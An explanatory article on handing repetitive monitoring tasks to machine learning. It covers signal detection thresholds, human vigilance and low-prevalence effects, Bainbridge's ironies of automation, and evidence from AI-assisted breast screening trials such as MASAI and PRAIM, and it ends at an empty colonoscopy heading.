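# Replacing repetitive human monitoring with machine learning: what is gained and what happens to oversight

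## What does it mean to hand a monitoring task to machine learning?

Monitoring means repeatedly checking cases or signals, nearly all of them normal, for the few that need action. Radiologists do this when they read screening mammograms, as do airport staff who look for explosives in luggage, technicians who look for cracks in aircraft wings, and operators who watch a power grid. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) treats such jobs as one kind of problem, in which a person or device repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question from evidence that is usually ambiguous, so some answers are wrong.

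Machine learning now does part of this work. A developer trains software on past cases with known outcomes, and the software then scores each new case by how closely it resembles the ones that turned out to matter. The share of cases a person still looks at varies by workplace, from all of them to almost none.

A real event that the monitor flags is a hit, and one that it passes as normal is a miss. A normal case that it flags is a false alarm, and one that it passes is a correct clearance.

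### One stream of 10,000 cases

In an invented stream of 10,000 cases, 50 contain a real event, so the prevalence, or share of cases with a real event, is 0.5 percent. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives the same figure as typical for cancer in European screening programmes. A model scores every case from 0 to 100. Most normal cases score low and most events score high, but the two groups overlap, so an odd-looking normal case may get a 70 and a faint event a 25. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the software then flags every case at or above it and clears the rest.

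| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 120 | 9,830 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 480 | 9,470 |
| 30 | 48 | 2 | 2,260 | 7,690 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 10 more events and adds 360 false alarms, or 36 for each extra event. Lowering it further to 30 catches only 8 more events and adds 1,780 false alarms, or more than 220 for each. The number of false alarms per extra event rises because almost all cases with lower scores are normal.

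As the threshold drops from 80 to 60 to 30, the detection rate, which is the share of real events that the monitor catches, rises from 60 to 80 to 96 percent. The false omission rate, which is the share of machine-cleared cases that contain the event, falls from about 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.03 percent. The false omission rate is low at all three settings mostly because the event is rare. A machine that cleared all 10,000 cases would catch no events, yet it would have a false omission rate of only 0.5 percent and would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

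Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5 percent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent might raise those figures to 95 and 50. Because few women screened have cancer, the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra cancers found. Among 10,000 women, 50 of them with cancer, a radiologist using the lower threshold would find seven or eight more cancers and flag nearly 3,000 more healthy women.

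The right threshold depends, on their account, on how common the event is and on the value of each kind of right and wrong answer. Many monitoring tasks involve rare events, which favor a strict threshold, and grave misses, which favor a lenient one, so the two considerations conflict. In the invented stream, moving the threshold from 60 to 30 is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than about 220 false alarms.

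In practice, a team may choose the cut-off to meet a target for workload or for missed cancers. Among the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, one Swedish team set its cut-off in advance so that the software would clear about half of all examinations. This fixed the amount of work saved but not the number of cancers missed. An American team set its cut-off just low enough to keep every cancer that radiologists had caught in a set of validation cases. That rule fixes the misses, at least on those cases, but the work saved depends on how many examinations score below the cut-off.

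Moving a threshold only exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both, the monitor must get better at telling events from normal cases, an ability that goes by the name of discriminability. Signal detection theory, the psychologists' standard account of decisions under uncertainty, treats it separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence an observer demands before reporting an event. For software the criterion is simply the threshold. If the evidence for events and for normal cases follows two bell curves of equal width, discriminability is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

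d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. All three rows of the table give a d′ of about 2.5, because they describe one model at three criteria. A model with a d′ of 3 could catch the same 40 events with roughly 150 false alarms instead of 480. (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is also the medical word for the detection rate, so the term needs care.)

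Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that a detection rate alone cannot show whether an inspector's threshold for reporting has changed or their ability to tell events from normal cases (discriminability). Suppose a human inspector's detection rate drops from 80 to 60 percent during a watch, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. If false alarms also drop, from 480 to 120, the inspector has become more reluctant to report but can still tell events from normal cases as well as before. If false alarms hold steady or rise, discriminability has worsened. If there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, they cannot fall much, and the two explanations become very hard to tell apart. Software keeps its threshold until someone changes it, whereas people's thresholds drift, and people also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

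### Four ways to divide the work

The same scores can leave people with very different amounts to review. Breast screening offers clear examples, partly because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can take over an existing role.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person reviews every case and the software marks suspicious spots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes two ways of using the marks. The clinician either reads the image unaided and then sees the marks, or has the marks available throughout. The order matters because a clinician who reads unaided first has formed an opinion before seeing the marks. Either way, a person still reviews all 10,000 cases, so any benefit has to come from catching more events, raising fewer false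 alarms or reading faster.

Software can also act as a second reader whose result counts towards the recall decision. In the most common version that Sossavi and colleagues found, it replaces one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist reads all 10,000 cases, and another specialist reads only those on which the radiologist and the software disagree. At a threshold of 60, the specialist sees at most the 520 cases the software flags plus those the radiologist flags. Some studies dropped this arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader flagged her, which protects against misses but also recalls women on every false alarm. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which added the software but kept both human readers, so it did not reduce anyone's reading. When the humans had decided against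 recall and the software favoured it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again, which added to the reading.

Rule-out goes further, because the software clears every case below a threshold and no person sees those cases. In a companion guidance, the FDA classes such products as computer-triage devices, separate from software that only marks images. It gives the example of a program that identifies normal MRI scans needing no review by a clinician. With a threshold of 30, the person in the invented stream sees 2,308 cases instead of 10,000. Those cases contain 48 of the 50 events, so prevalence among the cases the person sees rises fourfold, to about 2 percent. The other 2 events are among the 7,692 cases that nobody opens, and the person may still miss some of the 48.

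Some designs clear the lowest-scoring cases and automatically recall the highest-scoring ones. Cut-offs at 30 and 80 would leave the person with 2,158 cases and 18 events, all from the middle of the range, where the model separates the two groups poorly. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, a person still saw every image, with one radiologist reading each low-scoring mammogram and two reading the highest-scoring ones. Full rule-out has since reached the market. On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a system that reports some mammograms as normal with no human review, as TechRepublic reported in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026).

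At the far end, the machine does all the checking and a person supervises the machine. The person gets a display, an alarm or a request for approval, and can open other cases if he or she chooses. This is rare in breast screening. Four papers in the review by Sossavi and colleagues tested software alone, and the reviewers left those results out of their pooled figures because the set-up has no direct counterpart in clinics. Industrial plants have worked this way for decades. A recent form involves AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step jobs, such as editing files or running commands, with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another while the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them.

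The choice among these arrangements can matter as much as the quality of the model. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* compares several placements of one commercial system on 249,402 past mammograms, with thresholds that cut the volume of human reading by about half each time. The detection rate fell by 1.58 percentage points when the software replaced the second reader, but rose by 1.33 points when it replaced both readers for the low-risk and high-risk cases. These were simulations on mammograms that radiologists had already read, so they could not show whether people read differently once the machine is there. Only two of the thirteen studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues were prospective.

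### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The classic argument that people do change comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London. The paper discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where automatic controllers had taken over normal operation and human operators stood by in case something abnormal happened.

In her argument, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job. The operator mainly has to watch that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone who can.

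Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people most easily remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who control a plant by hand may even come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also noted a concern that later generations of operators will lack the skills that the first supervisors of an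 automated plant bring from years of manual work.

People cannot pay effective attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. People stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time, a habit now known as automation complacency. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task", is that the organisation installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. A person cannot follow a fast computer's decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable on the whole. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is doubtful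 that it is good enough to assess them.

Automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice on the job. Simulators can help, but they can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen.

Not all of this applies to a radiologist or a track inspector. A mammogram stays the same while the reader gets back into practice, so the points about manual control and sudden takeover matter less. The "impossible task" is also different. Given time, a radiologist can check the machine's result on any one image, but checking all of them would use up the hours the machine was meant to save. The points about fading knowledge and about watching a reliable system depend much less on the setting, and they apply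 directly to rule-out and supervision.

Bainbridge reasoned from a modest number of studies, and later evidence has mostly left her questions open. Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed her influence in the 2017 paper *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. He judged that the problems remained despite decades of research and a series of accidents that demonstrated them. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring an automatic controller. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies partly on early findings and users' own reports, so for agents the claim is still closer to a well-grounded prediction than to a measured effect.

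An organisation that hands over a monitoring task therefore gains a monitor that does not tire and applies a steady threshold, and it spares people from checking thousands of normal cases. But fewer people watch the stream, those who remain get less practice and face a harder mix of cases, and an event that scores below the threshold may pass with nobody in a position to notice it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends first on how much people were catching before.

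## How well do people do repetitive monitoring on their own?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force needed to know how long an airborne radar operator could usefully watch a screen, so the British psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step every second, like the hand of a clock. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

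Mackworth published the results in 1948. After 30 minutes people had lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency, and the air force cut its operators' shifts sharply. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

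The size of the decline varies a good deal. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories, each of which presented about 30 signals an hour in a place the observer knew. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. A person with nothing else to do might thus miss between a sixth and a third of the signals at the start of a watch, and between a quarter and nearly half by the end.

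### Why detection falls during a watch

Early experiments disagreed about how observers change during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only that observers adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they lost discriminability. Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that the answer depends on the task. He sorted the published experiments by their features and found that discriminability had fallen only in tasks where events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, and not in all of those.

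He then tested the idea with sounds. Some listeners heard bursts of noise and had to notice a tone inside a few of them, so each burst contained all the information they needed. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In every condition, listeners reported fewer signals and raised fewer false alarms as time went on, which indicates a stricter criterion. Discriminability fell only among those who judged loudness at the fast rate. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, discriminability similarly fell when people had to notice that both of two lights had dimmed, but not when they could compare one light with the other.

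On this account, an inspector who must notice when an item on a fast production line is slightly too dark risks a real loss of ability. A radiologist who compares images of the two breasts side by side, at their own pace, should be at less risk.

In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that in most of them, people got worse at telling signals from non-signals as the task went on. These included many slow tasks and tasks that did not require people to remember a standard for comparison. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected that this decline may be illusory, because people in modern vigilance tasks raise so few false alarms.

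When false alarms are rare, a change of criterion can look like a loss of ability. Suppose an observer's detection rate falls from 80 percent in the first half of a session to 60 percent in the second, while the true false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,500. In both halves d′ is 3.9, so only the criterion has changed. But if each half contains 500 normal events, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either. Because d′ is not finite when the false-alarm rate is zero, researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead, which here gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 for both halves. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.9 to 3.3.

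Thomson and colleagues tested their objection by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures, which caused more false alarms. They compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures and found that the criterion had become stricter but discriminability had not changed. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal and found a stricter criterion, a loss of discriminability and more lapses, moments when the observer fails to respond at all. Another team applied the same method to a larger set of data and found lapses instead of a loss of discriminability.

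Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss of discriminability, the ability to tell events from non-events, can be an artefact, but they think it is unwarranted to conclude that discriminability never falls. The best-established part of the decline is that observers adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report an event. The cause matters in practice because an organisation can recover events lost to a strict criterion if it tolerates more false alarms, but this doesn't help when the observer has stopped looking.

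### Rare targets

Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, whereas a mammogram or an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the person moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not get worse at detecting such lasting signals during a watch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites recent research suggesting that detection may not decline over time in clinical mammogram reading. However, people doing these jobs miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

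The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. They asked untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images that imitated the overlapping shapes of a baggage X-ray. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. (These figures are from Kunar and colleagues; *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) puts the lower prevalence at 2 percent.) False alarms also fell at the lower prevalence. In a stream of 10,000 cases with 50 events, a monitor with the lower miss rate would miss three or four events, and one with the higher rate would miss 15.

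Low-prevalence experiments need thousands of images to produce a handful of targets, and radiologists don't have time to read that many extra mammograms for research. Wolfe and his colleagues therefore had radiologists read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in two settings. First, the radiologists read the cases together, so prevalence was 50 percent. The team also slipped the cases into the hospital's normal workflow, with the radiologists' consent, spreading them over many months so that prevalence stayed low. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers planted in the workflow, more than double their miss rate when cancers were common, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

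Wolfe notes that breast screening misses an estimated 20 to 30 percent of cancers, and suggests that low prevalence may account for perhaps half of these errors. That inference is rough, because the team chose fairly subtle cancers and a busy clinic differs from a research session in more than prevalence. Still, the result is hard to attribute to bored students, and Wolfe reports similar effects among cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical samples, and newly trained airport screeners.

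Reported miss rates are worse for airport screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites rates as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. Rarity cannot fully explain a rate that high. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image while anxious passengers queue. The objects in a bag also overlap unpredictably, and some harmless ones appear in the same colours as weapons and explosives.

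Wolfe and Michael Van Wert attribute the low-prevalence effect to people giving up sooner on an image in which they have found nothing and demanding more evidence before they call something a target. Both habits are sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, since "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer, but they are harmful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

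The same adjustment may explain part of the decline over a watch. People often begin a session expecting more signals than they will get, and become stricter about what they report as they learn how few there are. Angus Craig found strong support for this idea when he reanalysed 30 published vigilance studies in 1978.

### What the pooled evidence adds

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30 percent of images contained a target with one in which 40 to 60 percent did. At low prevalence, people set a stricter criterion for reporting a target. The shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), and it grew with the gap in prevalence between the two conditions. People's ability to distinguish images with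 a target from those without showed no reliable change. The size of the shift did not differ reliably between professional searchers and novices.

Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the studies really differed, and doubt that unpublished results could overturn the finding. They could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the low-prevalence conditions they included were between 2 and 5 percent, and few were below 1 percent, the range for cancer screening.

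Their new finding is that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right than when they gave no feedback, although the estimate is imprecise. This is probably because nearly all the feedback at low prevalence confirms a correct "nothing there", which teaches people how rare targets are. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but all the evidence for this came from a single publication.

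Radiologists seldom learn promptly whether a mammogram they cleared was normal, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect of low prevalence. In one recent experiment on recognising leukaemia-related blood cells, neither novices nor experts became more reluctant to report the cells at low prevalence unless they received feedback. But the radiologists who read planted cancers in their ordinary work had partial feedback at best, and they still missed far more at low prevalence. The lack of feedback in real screening probably weakens the effect without removing it.

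If the problem is mainly one of criterion, it should be possible to push people the other way, and Kunar and colleagues did so. They showed people without medical training 500 mammograms, 4 percent of which contained a cancer. After each block, they falsely told one group that it was missing about 40 percent of the cancers and that most people missed 20 percent. That group then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with a cancer from those without. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback have had much the same result in other experiments.

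Other attempts to reduce misses have mostly failed, including forcing people to slow down and showing them half of the display at a time. Reports conflict on whether double reading helps. Peltier and Becker list an experiment with two searchers among the failures, whereas Kunar and colleagues report that double reading reduced misses in that experiment and in a later one of their own.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment on rare targets in which 3 of 40 participants found none of them and 8 found them all. In their own study of 141 students, a few short tests of memory, attention, introversion and performance with common targets accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy with rare ones. Students who did well also tended to search longer before giving up. A machine that beats the average person may therefore still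 do worse than the best people, and an employer could get better results by choosing monitors carefully. But the participants were students looking for a letter T among Ls, so the tests would need to be tried on working screeners before employers relied on them.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

In a study by Wolfe and two colleagues, 20 of 24 radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted into one scan. A chest scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, that the radiologist scrolls through. The gorilla appeared in five slices. The study tested a version of a common argument for keeping humans in monitoring jobs, which is that a person will notice something odd that nobody asked them to look for.

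The radiologists were looking for small, round, white shapes, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black. People searching for one kind of object tend to filter out things that look different, which helps with the task but makes them more likely to miss anything unexpected. Wolfe stresses that attention works this way in everyone and that these were not bad radiologists.

The 83 percent can't be taken as the rate at which radiologists miss real surprises, because the study used one odd image and a small group of readers, and radiologists aren't trained to look for gorillas. But they do have to notice things they weren't looking for. A radiologist checking for lung cancer, for example, should also report a broken rib. Searchers are also more likely to miss a second target once they have found a first, even when both are the same kind. So a human reader gives some protection against the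 unexpected, as the four who saw the gorilla show, but much less than the argument assumes.

People can also miss a target they look straight at. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists have traditionally divided misses into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the eyes never land on the target. In the second, they rest on it for less than about half a second. In the third, the radiologist examines it at length and still does not report it.

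### The strain of watching, and whether the laboratory exaggerates it

Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that monitoring is hard work, though psychologists had long regarded it as dull but undemanding. They reasoned that holding attention on a stream of nearly identical events draws steadily on a limited mental resource. People who do demanding vigilance tasks typically rate the workload as high, and finish more distressed and less engaged than they began. Lighter monitoring can tire people in a different way. In a two-hour simulation in which 131 students checked images from several drones, engagement fell steeply but distress did not rise.

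Some researchers doubt that any of these findings apply to real workplaces. Working monitors take breaks, talk to colleagues and switch between tasks, and their displays are richer than a pointer on a blank dial. Experienced operators may also know when trouble is likely and save their attention for it. Mackworth's own results give this objection some support, since a single telephone call could restore performance. Later methods give it more, because some researchers made signals harder to detect or required a confidence rating after every event to measure d′ properly, which made their tasks even less like real jobs. But the artificial conditions could also make monitors look better than they would at work, because thirty signals an hour is far more than most of them see there, and people are less willing to report a signal when signals are rare.

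Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that task structure, experience and feedback change how much performance declines during monitoring. But their review of occupational studies found that performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. Among lifeguards, experience and the number of bathers affected the size of the decline, but neither prevented it.

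This is good evidence that the decline is not limited to Mackworth's dial, but weaker evidence of how large it is. Sharpe and colleagues cite effect sizes (partial eta squared) above 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. But this statistic excludes variation explained by other factors, and often differences between people too, so a small but very consistent decline can produce a high value. They also cite radiologists who became slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, but that may reflect lost sleep more than prolonged monitoring.

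The objection is strongest for work like mammogram reading, where the image stays in view and the reader sets the pace, and weakest for long, passive monitoring for brief signals. Sharpe and colleagues warn that AI tools are turning more jobs into this kind of passive monitoring.

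## Where has automating routine monitoring brought measurable gains?

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the second, commercial software called Transpara assigned each examination to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the missed cancers, which took longer to count.

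### How the MASAI trial worked

Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they switched on the software's marks only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall any woman whose score was in roughly the top 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

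Sixteen radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results. But they knew which group they were reading, and some may have looked more carefully because of it.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
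| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), while recalling only seven more healthy women. Greater willingness to recall women would by itself have raised false alarms along with detected cancers, so screening with AI appears to have been better at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women. Discriminability (d′), calculated from the figures in the table, rises from about 2.8 to 3.0.

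A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial measured a person working with software. The radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 39 percent of the 655 women it placed in its top risk group. If the software had recalled all 655 by itself, about 400 more women would have come back for tests, most of them presumably healthy. Gommers said in the press release that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

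The design also deliberately used the low-prevalence effect. Sorting by risk creates a large group of examinations with very few cancers and a small group with many. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know which group they were reading, so that they would raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. Nobody yet knows how much of the gain came from this and how much from the marks on the images. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the software on the control group's mammograms to find out.

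### Did the software reduce missed cancers?

A woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests within weeks, including a biopsy that settles whether she has cancer. If her mammogram looks clear, she has no biopsy, so doctors learn of a missed cancer only when they diagnose it later. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). Lång said in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the interval cancer rate also stands in for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to measure.

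Only some interval cancers were missed by a reader at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37, or 31 percent. The other 82 mammograms looked normal even in hindsight, and some of those cancers had probably grown after the screening. Counting interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader misses and the next screening round catches.

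In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The team had decided beforehand to call the AI arrangement "non-inferior", meaning no worse within an agreed margin, if the data ruled out an increase of 20 percent or more. The result met this criterion narrowly, since by the standard calculation two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20.

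The trial would establish a reduction only if the whole interval lay below 1. If the software made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). Yet *The Lancet*'s press release, which ecancer republished as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), announced a 12 percent reduction. Science Media Centre Spain repeated the figure as a result in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) called the decrease significant. Twelve percent is the trial's best estimate, but it comes from a difference of 11 women among more than 100,000.

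The press release also listed fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The agreement is encouraging, but the counts overlap heavily because one cancer can belong to all three groups. Even for aggressive subtypes, where the gap is widest, the ratio has a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

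The improvement in detection rate has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 (80 percent) with AI and 262 out of 355 (74 percent) without. If both groups had had the same rate of interval cancers, the AI group's detection rate would still have been about 78 percent.

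Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, so, apart from chance, most of the other 65 must be cancers that would not have been discovered within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, and those women can be treated earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment.

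Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and are the main worry for overdiagnosis. None of the in situ increase was in the lowest grade of the most common type. However, the largest rise among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive. The next screening round should help settle the matter. If the software found cancers early, that round should find fewer in the AI group than in the control group. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

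### Does the gain hold up outside Sweden?

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but had a weaker design. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used AI to read the mammograms. Vara supplied the software and employs some of the paper's authors, although the lead author is at the University of Lübeck.

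Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. The software tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their minds in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal.

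With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They also recalled slightly fewer women. But these detection rates are statistically adjusted estimates. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment more than doubled the gain.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the control group with more of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for it by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. When they ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should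 have had no effect, they found almost no effect. The correction moves the result in the expected direction, but its size depends on a statistical model, whereas MASAI used random assignment.

The extra cancers found in PRAIM also differed from those in MASAI. More than half were in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. PRAIM also did not follow women long enough to count interval cancers.

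Results from other breast screening studies vary. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist working with AI in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women. In Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with a fifth fewer recalls and a third less reading work. However, Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screening examinations and found no average gain in detection (ratio 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07).

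The pooled result may understate cancer detection, because most of those studies used old mammograms. If the software flags an old mammogram that both radiologists cleared, the researchers often cannot know whether the woman had cancer, because nobody recalled her at the time. Still, the pooled result is a good reason not to expect MASAI's 29 percent increase in detection elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, points out that the evidence from randomised trials for higher detection comes from one country and one AI system, and calls for a second trial in another health system.

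In November 2026, NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that recruitment had started for a trial of nearly 700,000 women at 30 British sites. At least one specialist will still look at every scan. Even this trial may be too small to confirm a 12 percent fall in interval cancers, the figure in the headlines. At MASAI's rates, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of that size.

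### Colonoscopy

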